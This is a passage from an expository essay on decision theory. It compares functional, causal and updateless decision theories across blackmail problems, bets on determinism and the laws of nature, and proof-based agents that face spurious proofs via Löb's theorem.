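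- paying: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000
- refusing: *t* × $1,000,000

So she refuses too. But suppose each agent has received the letter, refused and found termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and she would have lost $1,001,000. Her answer implies that a predictor who never errs would have made an error. The FDT agent says that the predictor would have foreseen her willingness to pay and would not have sent the letter, so she would have lost $1,000,000 to the termites and paid nothing.

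As with the transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, both branches conflict with something the agent knows. CDT's branch conflicts with the predictor's infallibility, and FDT's conflicts with the letter in her hand. Yudkowsky and Soares take the CDT agent's odd answer as a hint of why CDT fails in other problems. A causal theorist can give the usual reply that CDT's branch only has to show what the act would cause, which here is a wasted $1,000. If the predictor is very accurate but not infallible, that branch is also possible, though unlikely.

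If the house has termites, an FDT agent loses the same amount whether her policy is to pay or refuse, so her reason to refuse comes entirely from the possibility that it has none. This is awkward, because once she is certain that she will refuse, she can infer from the letter that the house has termites. If she put *t* = 1 into her calculation, the two policies would tie, while a CDT agent would still have a reason to keep her $1,000. The FDT agent avoids the tie by using her prior probability of termites, as she does when she sees the bomb. In the MIRI dialogue, Soares describes her as acting as though she might be in a house with a letter and no termites. The predictor has to consider that situation, and it sends no letter to a house without termites because she would refuse to pay there.

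*Cheating Death in Damascus* obscures this difference between the theories. In its equation for FDT, an agent who would pay loses $1,001,000 if she has termites, although she would have received no letter and so paid nothing. That figure belongs in the CDT agent's branch, though the equation still favours refusing.

### A program that the blackmailer can't stop

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the termite case blackmail, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and an owner who would refuse to pay only ever gets a free warning about her house. Mechanical blackmail is closer to ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the victim, and has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She starts the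 program, which also sends the victim a letter, if and only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

It matters that she can't stop the program. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analyse a threatener who is free to back down. They find that the threat can't extract money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, because the victim can refuse and expect nothing to happen. The victim can't expect that when a program will carry out the threat automatically.

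CDT and EDT agents who get the letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer foresees this, so she runs the program. When an FDT agent considers refusing, it imagines a case in which the blackmailer foresaw the refusal and never ran the program. Refusing then costs nothing and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses.

Now suppose that the blackmailer always recognises a payer, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. The average costs are:

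- paying: $1,000
- refusing: *e* × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy if *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she will lose $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the 0.11% rate as 0.011%, at which refusing would cost only $110.) XOR blackmail has no such threshold, because paying never prevents the loss.

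In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a researcher demands $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost the agent $150 million. Refusing is the better policy unless the researcher would deploy the virus against more than two-thirds of refusers. This threshold is the demand divided by the damage. Refusing can therefore be the better policy even if blackmailers predict badly, provided the demand is large relative to the damage, but if the demand is relatively small, they must predict very well for refusing to be better.

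### When the threat has already been made

In Schwarz's objection to FDT, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how you will react, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter other blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

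A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer would threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. An FDT agent would therefore almost always pay the dollar in real life. Schwarz replied that such a reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that his objection to FDT needs only a possible case in which the agent accepts ruin to save a dollar.

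Schwarz doesn't regard this as a proof and grants that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises. As with Bomb, someone might suggest that the person deciding could exist only in the predictor's reasoning. Schwarz answers that nothing a real person does could make them merely hypothetical.

### Blackmailers who ignore the victim's policy

Refusing can't deter a blackmailer who runs the program whatever the victim's policy is. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so an FDT agent pays. An agent who can't tell whether she faces a blackmailer of this kind refuses only if *e*, the probability that the program would run even if she were a refuser, is below 0.1%.

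This seems to give blackmailers a reason to stop predicting only if almost every victim pays. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 whenever a victim refuses, so if she threatens everyone, she makes money only if fewer than about one victim in a thousand refuses. A small minority of stubborn people could therefore make her threats unprofitable, although an FDT agent whose choice doesn't affect the blackmailer's plans has no selfish reason to refuse.

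But the blackmailer might have stopped predicting individuals because she foresaw that FDT agents would pay any blackmailer who stopped. Her plan would then depend on their policy after all, and refusing might be better. *Commitment and Extortion* studies such conflicts by assuming an order in which the players commit themselves, and defines extortion as a set of commitments in which each is the best response to the earlier ones. With a predictor, we can't infer who committed first from the order of events, because a blackmailer who acts first may still be responding to the victim's policy. An FDT agent needs a graph that shows which policy depends on which, but the description of the problem may not determine one.

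It is also unclear what an FDT agent should do if the blackmailer chooses victims by their profession, or from records of how similar people behaved. The same problem arose with the predictor who checks nationality. Neal acknowledges that imagining a different output for one's own function might mean imagining that the people in the records acted differently too.

### Becoming someone who refuses

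The earlier argument about precommitment applies here too. CDT recommends paying, but if there is still time to influence the prediction, it also recommends becoming someone who wouldn't pay. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, makes this point with a man who follows CDT and pays, but would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT also recommends building artificial agents that refuse.

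As with Parfit's drugged man, the causal theorist doesn't have to call the resulting act rational. Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who has bound herself to one-box makes no decision when she reaches the boxes and only carries out her plan. The same could be said of a victim who has bound herself to refuse.

In the earlier essay, Schwarz suggests that agents could also be designed to resist blackmail by giving a CDT agent a vengeful streak. If she would rather ruin the blackmailer along with herself than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know this will usually leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, she must value revenge at more than $999,000. Her vengefulness would also lead her to refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, whom an FDT agent would pay. The reader who corrected Schwarz about small demands objects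 that this approach abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies.

Precommitment doesn't help a CDT agent against a predictor who has already studied it, as in the example of the 6 a.m. brain scan. Soares and Fallenstein show what such an agent can lose in a problem they call retro blackmail. A researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will do so. If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, the researcher won't deploy the virus.

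A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself so that it can't pay, because it treats the behaviour of the code the researcher is studying as independent of its own choice. If it is certain that this code would leave itself unchanged, it expects the researcher to deploy the virus whatever it does. Being unable to pay would then cost it $150 million instead of $100 million, so it would give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Choosing whole policies doesn't solve the problem if the agent still judges them only by their causal effects. It also has to take into account, as an FDT agent does, that the code the researcher studies would make the same choice.

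Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent wouldn't want to switch to CDT even while holding a blackmail letter, because an agent who would switch is a tempting target. As far as they know, FDT never recommends replacing itself in a fair problem, roughly one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* disputes this with games in which someone copies a player and the player then learns which role she has. An FDT agent updates on her role, unlike a UDT agent, so a player who knew about the game beforehand would choose to follow UDT. The objection applies to FDT as the 2017 paper defines it, but not necessarily to the version that chooses whole policies, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

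## Bets on the laws of nature: impossible branches in causal decision theory

An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't return. If the world is deterministic, a CDT agent also has to suppose something impossible, given the past and the laws of nature, even though her task seems easier because she only has to suppose that her arm goes up instead of down.

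Determinism is the view that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, settle what happens at every other time. Suppose determinism is true and an agent lowers her arm. Yesterday's state and the laws guaranteed that she would, so no possible world has the same state yesterday, the same unbroken laws and a raised arm. If she imagines raising it instead, she must also imagine a different past, a violation of the laws or an impossible world.

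Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains why this is awkward for CDT. A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed because she can't affect it. She can't affect the laws either, so it seems she should hold them fixed too. But under determinism, she can't hold both the laws and the whole past fixed when she considers an act she won't perform.

### A small breach or a different past

On David Lewis's account, as *Causal Decision Theory is false* explains it, the nearest world where someone acts differently violates our laws of nature through a "small miracle" shortly before the act. If Richard Nixon had pressed the button on his washing machine, perhaps one neuron would have fired that in fact did not, and an hour later his clothes would have been ready.

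Lewis's branch is logically consistent because the miracle breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens. The branch still conflicts with what a determinist believes about her own world, much as an FDT agent's branch can conflict with the full box in front of her.

Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman, hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. On their view, if I had blinked a moment ago, the universe would have been slightly different at every earlier time. Dorr argues that the differences could be tiny, such as a few atoms in other places, and that this is easier to accept than different laws. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, reply that it is still a drawback to say that if I had dropped a cup, the initial state of the universe would have been different.

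Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore this choice, because neither a stray neuron nor a displaced atom affects whether it rains. The choice matters when the payoffs depend on the laws or the past.

### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed devised several bets of this kind. In one, P is the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, determined that the agent would now lower her hand. By raising or lowering it, she chooses between two bets on P:

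| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | $1 | −$10 |

She is certain that determinism is true. If she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should obviously lower it.

CDT recommends raising it. Let *p* be her probability that P is true. P concerns the distant past and the laws of the actual world, so a small miracle in a branch doesn't change whether P is true there, and *p* is the same in both branches:

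- raising: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $11*p* − $1
- lowering: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10

Raising is worth $9 more whatever *p* is, just as two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in Newcomb's problem. But a two-boxer facing a fallible predictor could find $1,001,000, while this agent knows that nobody could collect the $10 under the actual laws.

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives another case. Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she considers 99% likely. If it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that if the proposition is true, it and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. She can therefore only lose by betting, but CDT initially values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90.

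Deliberating as one would in Death in Damascus doesn't help her. Her beliefs settle where betting has an expected value of zero, which happens when she considers the proposition about 0.1% likely. By then she is about 99.9% confident that she will make a bet she can't win.

Some causal theorists accept that Simone should bet. Sandgren and Williamson object that this is wishful thinking, because the bet can turn out well only in a world with different laws.

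### Betting on the laws

In Williamson and Sandgren's version of Ahmed's other main case, a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a certain deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Her evidence is excellent, and she is almost certain that it does. She can endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right, which she values at 1, with being wrong at 0. This case doesn't need a strange proposition about what the past determines.

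She should clearly endorse L. But Lewis's branches give the following results, assuming that if L is in fact false, it would be false whatever she wrote:

| What is actually the case | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | Right | Right, because denying it would breach L |
| L is true and she denies it | Wrong, because endorsing it would breach L | Wrong |
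| L is false | Wrong | Right |

If L is true and determines that she will endorse it, she could deny it only if L were false, and then her denial would be correct. So whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it.

The value of endorsing L is the probability that L is true and she endorses it. The value of denying L is that probability plus the probability that L is false. If she is 99% confident in L, CDT therefore recommends denying it, by a margin of 0.01. CDT goes wrong because it scores her denial in a branch where the laws have changed, although it doesn't imply that she can cause them to change.

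The different-past view gives the sensible answer to this bet and to Ahmed's bet on the past, but it has trouble with other decisions. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. In a paper, she must endorse or deny the claim that the universe was in that state. If acting differently would require a different past, CDT lets her deny it, by the same reasoning as before.

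### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act will handle every such bet, provided the theory has the usual form. In that form, supposing an act produces probabilities in which the act is certain, and the act's value is the expected utility by those probabilities. The theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce have this form, and so does EDT.

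Let D be a deterministic system of laws that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she now raises her hand. H describes only the state in 1900, so it can be true even if D is false. The same agent, with the same beliefs, considers two decisions:

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right.
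- **Newcomb on the past.** She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 for keeping her hand down.

In Newcomb on the past, H plays the role of the full box and keeping her hand down plays the role of two-boxing. She can't affect the state of the world in 1900, so the dominance argument applies. A causal theorist will want her to keep her hand down in this decision, however large the big prize is compared with the small one, and to raise it in the bet on the laws. Elga's result follows in four steps:

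1. Suppose she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true as well. In this branch, then, D is at most as likely as H.
2. If H were even slightly more likely in the raising branch than in the other, a large enough prize for H would make raising better. To keep her hand down for every pair of prizes, H must be at most as likely in the raising branch as in the other.
3. Suppose she keeps her hand down. If H is true, D must be false, because H and D together would have made her raise it. In this branch, H is at most as likely as D's falsehood.
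4. Putting these together, D is at most as likely in the raising branch as D's falsehood is in the other. So endorsing D is never better than denying it.

Fixing the prizes at $1,000,000 and $1,000 hardly helps. Two-boxing is then compatible with H being up to 0.001 more likely in the raising branch, so endorsing D can be better than denying it, but by less than 0.001.

Elga also shows why we cannot simply hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence here. If supposing an act changed neither the probability of D nor that of H, the raising branch would require H to be at least as likely as D, and the other branch would require the same of H's falsehood. Since D is more than 50% likely, H and its falsehood would both have to be more than 50% likely, which is impossible.

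EDT avoids the conflict by rejecting two-boxing. A causal theorist has to give up the sensible bet, two-boxing in this special case, or the usual form of theory. Elga, a causal theorist himself, finds all three appealing and wishes he didn't have to choose.

James Joyce has suggested another way to avoid the problem. He denies that the agent faces a real decision when the laws and the past leave her only one option, so he ignores the possibility that the deterministic laws are true when working out what she should do. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, objects with a simple bet. Someone almost certain of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she should bet against it to win the dollar.

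### Beliefs that shift during deliberation

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both verdicts that causal theorists want. The prizes affect how an agent's beliefs shift while she deliberates, so she could start both of Elga's problems with the same beliefs and finish them with different ones.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would leave. She starts 75% confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and leaving $3.75. She becomes more confident that she will stay, and she stays. In a Newcomb version, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. Leaving is always worth $5 more, so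 she becomes sure that she will leave.

Fusco accepts that no single set of beliefs can support both choices in Elga's problems, but argues that one set of starting beliefs can lead to both. The New Jersey cases are a poor model for this because, at the 75% starting point, CDT already recommends staying in one and leaving in the other, so there is no conflict for deliberation to remove.

Elga's proof also applies to the beliefs an agent has at the end of deliberation. Suppose she has become sure that she will raise her hand to endorse D, and that D and the state of the world in 1900 together guaranteed this. If CDT holds that state fixed, D is false in the branch where she keeps her hand down, so she would also have been right to deny D. Her new confidence therefore gives her no reason to prefer endorsing D.

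The difficulty is clearer if she faces both problems at once, with a correct verdict on D paying $2,000 in addition to the prizes in Newcomb on the past. Fusco says she can end up confident that raising her hand is better, because $2,000 is more than the $1,000 for keeping it down. But this comparison assumes that neither the $1,000,000 nor the truth of D would change with her choice. If only the past stays fixed, she would still get the $2,000 by keeping her hand down, since D would be false. If only the laws stay fixed, she would lose the $1,000,000 by keeping it down. Elga showed that the probabilities of the past and the laws can't both stay fixed.

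Fusco could hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other. Elga finds this approach worth exploring, but notes that nobody has given a general rule for choosing what to hold fixed, especially in mixed cases like this one. With such a rule, we would no longer need shifting beliefs to explain the two verdicts.

### Ignoring breaches and allowing impossible worlds

Sandgren and Williamson keep CDT's counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Simone would win a car if the proposition were true and she bet, but she knows that this would violate the actual laws. They say the counterfactual is true but irrelevant to her decision. Their "selective" version of CDT discards any combination of act and circumstances that the agent knows to be unlawful, then rescales the remaining probabilities for each act. For Simone, betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. In Ahmed's bet on the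 past, raising her hand is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent usually doesn't know that any combination is unlawful, so she still takes both boxes.

This doesn't help the scientist, because she doesn't know which act the laws determine and so has nothing to discard. Williamson and Sandgren offer two repairs for her case.

The simpler repair changes what the bet is about. Perhaps the scientist is betting on the laws of the actual world, not on the laws of whatever world she would be in if she acted differently. If L is the actual system of laws, denying it is a mistake even in a branch where a miracle breaks it. But a claim about which laws govern this particular world is either true in every possible world or false in every one. If probabilities are spread over possible worlds in the usual way, such a claim can only get probability 1 or 0. So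 this repair, like LDT, needs a theory that lets her be uncertain about necessary truths.

The other repair uses impossible worlds. On this approach, the nearest world in which she acts differently has the same past and laws as the actual world, even though these rule out that act. She would then be right to endorse L if it is true and to deny it if it is false. To adopt this repair, a causal theorist must reject Nolan's principle that possible worlds are always nearer than impossible ones, as Nolan himself does.

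Williamson and Sandgren can allow some impossible worlds without allowing all of them, because they treat a world as more distant, other things being equal, the more impossible things happen in it. For example, a world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much nearer than one in which every sentence is true. This ordering also excludes worlds in which the scientist both endorses L and doesn't, where she could win by denying L because she also endorsed it.

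Both repairs increase the need for the selective rule. Suppose a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. If you think you are 5% likely to take it, CDT values taking it at 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $10 = $94.50, because the branch where you take the bet can now include the impossible combination of taking it and not actually taking it. The selective rule discards that combination, so you refuse the bet.

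Combining a repair with the selective rule handles all the bets so far, but Kment finds one that it gets wrong. Let P again be the proposition that the past and the laws determined that the agent would lower her hand. The agent is certain of determinism, and yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. She wins $1 for raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and $1 for lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises it, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which is 40% likely. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which is 60% likely.

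Winning and losing are both lawful for either act, so the selective rule discards nothing. With *p* as the probability of P, raising her hand is worth *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*) dollars and lowering it is worth 0.6 × *p* dollars. The rule recommends raising it, which is worth $0.40 more. The rule would give the right answer if it treated P and the coin as separate circumstances, but Sandgren and Williamson deliberately distinguish circumstances only as finely as needed to specify what each act would lead to.

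They also leave open how sure the agent must be that an outcome is unlawful before she ignores it. If she must be certain, even a 99% chance that winning is unlawful makes no difference. If 99% is enough, someone has to explain why 98.99% isn't.

### Matching the facts that the decision does not affect

Kment argues that an agent should accept every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and ask how good each option is given those facts, instead of comparing what her acts would cause. If those facts rule an option out, that option has no branch. She therefore evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it, and never has to imagine a miracle.

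This gives the right answer to both the bet on the past and the bet with the coin. P is false given that the unaffected facts allow her to raise her hand, and true given that they allow her to lower it.

Kment's theory mixes CDT and EDT. An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts leave all her options open should follow CDT, and one who is certain that they determine her act should follow EDT. If an agent is unsure, the value of each option is a weighted average of the values that CDT and EDT assign to it.

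A convinced determinist should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she thinks box B is 50% likely to be full and the predictor is 99% accurate. If she thinks the past makes one of her options 99.99% likely but doesn't guarantee it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees her choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because the values depend on how likely the box is to be full given that an option is possible, and this probability jumps too. That explains the jump, but many two-boxers will find it hard to accept that their choice should depend on whether they are certain of determinism or only nearly certain.

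The theory can also recommend betting against laws that are probably true. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message:

| Probability | Message |
|---|---|
| 60% | L is true and determines that you will deny it |
| 10% | L is true and determines that you will endorse it |
| 30% | L is false and the laws are indeterministic |

L is 70% likely to be true. But you can endorse it only if one of the last two messages is true, and given that, L is only 25% likely to be true. You can deny it only if the first or last message is true, and given that, L is about 33% likely to be false. So you should deny L. Kment defends this by arguing that you can't be right by endorsing L in a situation where you can't endorse it.

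### Foreknowledge

An agent may also know something about the future that seems to settle her decision. Sandgren and Williamson mention someone who learns from an oracle or a time traveller that she will die in tomorrow's battle. They don't say whether she should ignore the outcomes in which she survives, but their selective rule can accommodate either answer.

An example that Kment adapts from Dorothy Edgington suggests how to treat some of these cases. Suppose you turn down lottery ticket 17, which then wins an indeterministic draw. If you had bought the ticket, you would have won. But if the company had used another, identical machine, a different number might have come up. We hold the result fixed when we imagine buying the ticket because the purchase doesn't affect the draw, whereas changing the machine does. By the same reasoning, if a reliable oracle had told you beforehand that 17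 would win, you should have bought the ticket, even though the machine gave it only a small chance of winning.

Gallow argues that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT. On this view, some of the apparent problems belong to theories of supposing, which must determine whether a foreseen fact stays fixed in a branch, and the others are new versions of old problems. The lottery case fits this view. The battle case is harder to explain this way, because the agent's choice might affect what she foresees.

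Gallow also defends counterfactuals that involve neither miracles nor a different past. On this view, even under determinism, if you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same and nothing would have violated the laws. Both claims sound right, but no possible world in which you choose otherwise makes both true, so the branch can't be a single complete possible world. Williamson and Sandgren report that Schwarz considered using incomplete or inconsistent outcomes in a similar way in 2014, but was unsure how an agent should assign values to contradictory ones. Assigning these values is easy for an agent who cares only about winning a bet, but it is much less clear how to do it if she cares about the whole state of the world.

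### Whether physics makes every counterfactual mathematical

Abram Demski has argued that CDT faces LDT's problem even without these bets. If physics is mathematics, the universe is something like a calculation, and its equations and starting state entail whatever the agent does. Supposing that she does something else then means supposing that the calculation has a different result. Demski thought a causal theorist should be able to make decisions in such a universe, and would therefore need a theory of mathematical counterfactuals too.

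One reader replied that a mathematical description of a physical system already lets us ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. We can pause a simulation of the universe, move the agent's arm and run the simulation forwards. The change breaks the simulated laws, but every later step is correct arithmetic. Similarly, we can alter a digit on a calculator's display without supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Demski agreed, and no longer endorses the argument as it stands.

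Demski also questions whether causal structure is easier to discover than logical structure. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation match its every choice. It might more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than work out that the two run on separate computers with no causal connection. This is a fair point about how a robot would learn, but it doesn't make the causal supposition impossible.

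Ahmed's and Elga's cases therefore give a stronger reason than Demski's argument to doubt that CDT's branches are unproblematic. An FDT agent can handle these cases by holding the past and the laws fixed and changing what follows from them. The laws produce her act partly by carrying out her decision function. If that function, impossibly, had a different output, the same state in 1900 and the same laws would have led to a different movement of her hand. With a graph drawn this way, she endorses the laws she believes in, lowers her hand in the bet on the past, and takes the equivalent of one box in Newcomb on the past. Elga's dilemma isn't a problem for her because she never wanted to two-box there.

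This approach gives sensible answers to the bets, but it has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and someone still has to draw the graph. Lewis's branches are consistent, and they cause trouble only when the payoffs depend on the laws or on what the past determines. A causal theorist who keeps them can still object that LDT's branches are impossible, but has to accept some very bad bets. A causal theorist who accepts Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds can't make that objection, but can still object that there is no agreed rule for what else changes when a function's output changes.

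## Programs that can prove what they will do

The approaches so far all require someone to decide what else would change if the agent's output were different, either by drawing a graph or by ranking impossible worlds. Proof-based UDT is meant to avoid that decision. The agent is a program that has its own code and the code of its environment, and it searches for mathematical proofs of what each action leads to.

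In the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe, A() is the program's output and E() is the resulting outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome *o*, it goes through the actions and returns the first action *a* for which Peano arithmetic proves

"if A() = *a*, then E() = *o*".

If the program never finds such a proof, it returns the first action on its list. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can describe how any program runs.

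Take the dilemma with an exact copy, where exploiting the copy is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. The search goes as follows:

- **Outcome 3, cooperate.** There is no proof, because a cooperator never gets 3.
- **Outcome 3, defect.** There is no proof, because the copy would defect too and the outcome would be 1.
- **Outcome 2, cooperate.** There is a proof, because both players run the same code. The program cooperates.

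Nobody has to tell the program where its copy is. If someone has rewritten the copy in another programming language, the search still works as long as PA can prove the two programs equivalent. This removes one of the difficulties with drawing graphs.

The procedure has to determine that no proof exists before it moves on to the next outcome, which no ordinary program can always do, so it needs an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of the best action, not as a program to run. It also fails when PA can't prove what an action leads to, for instance because the environment is random.

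A worse problem is that in logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose we use the procedure to find what a program should output when High leads to 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA can prove that the program doesn't output Med, so PA can also prove "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". The procedure therefore recommends Med if it checks Med before High, and gives the right answer, High, only if it checks High before Med.

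### The $5 and $10 problem

A program can mislead itself in the same way. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get as much money as it can. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

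The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that one special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

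1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it can describe the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

People call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the claim about the $10 is true if the agent takes the $5.

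The example slightly favors the $5, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent might act on the first proof it found about both options. In this simple environment, the shortest proof gives the correct payoffs. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a more convoluted environment, even one that provably pays the same, makes the correct proof longer and hardly affects the length of the spurious one. Slight uncertainty doesn't help either, because if the agent is 95% sure that it faces this problem, the same argument can hold within that 95%.

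Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the failure to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. The argument requires a proof in PA that the agent will find a certain proof if it exists. When the agent acts on the first payoff it finds for each action, this step requires knowing the order of the search. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source. The agent checks that the proof is valid, but this doesn't protect it, because spurious proofs are valid.

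Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. If PA proved that two FairBots cooperate, both would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove it, so they cooperate even if they are not copies of each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for copies of a program that searches only for proofs up to a certain length, and weakens an earlier assumption about how efficiently the proof system can check its own proofs. So a proof can be self-fulfilling without being spurious, and a repair that ruled out all self-fulfilling proofs would also prevent this cooperation.

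### Keeping the choice unprovable

Proof-based UDT avoids spurious proofs when it reasons about itself, because it checks the best outcome first. If PA proves that the program won't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome. The program must therefore return either that action, which would make PA wrong, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If PA proves only truths, the program gets the best outcome. If PA doesn't rule out any action, none of its conditionals is true merely because the action is impossible. So with the two bills, the program takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein still find it troubling that the procedure can misjudge other programs, such as the one that always outputs Low.

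Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) adds a safeguard devised by Nesov, known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. If PA proves only truths, the agent never acts on this rule, because doing so would make a proven statement false. But the rule guarantees that the agent can't prove which actions it won't take.

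Slepnev uses the rule to prove that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's own program. PA can prove from the environment's code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, and then the rule would make the agent one-box. So PA can't prove a second value for one-boxing, and the same argument works for two-boxing.

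Benson-Tilsen shows that the two safeguards are closely related. Among simple agents that know their own search order, the only strategy that guarantees the best payoff is to start by testing each action for the highest conceivable payoff. This works like playing chicken, because an action that the agent provably won't take appears to have that payoff. Benson-Tilsen finds the result unappealing because the agent is deliberately limiting its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

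Löb's theorem also makes it hard to show that agents that act only on what they can prove would keep their own design. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid this problem by studying agents that maximise expected utility. They sketch basic results on when such agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of UDT.

### Modal UDT and predictors that use proofs

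Modal UDT expresses the search from best outcome to worst in provability logic, a simple logic for reasoning about what is provable. For each problem where the outcome provably depends only on which action the agent takes, we can add true axioms to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival of the same kind if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival would choose and receive.

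Different problems need different axioms. No single theory of this kind can do best in every problem, because for any such theory, someone can design a problem that rewards an agent only for acting differently from that theory.

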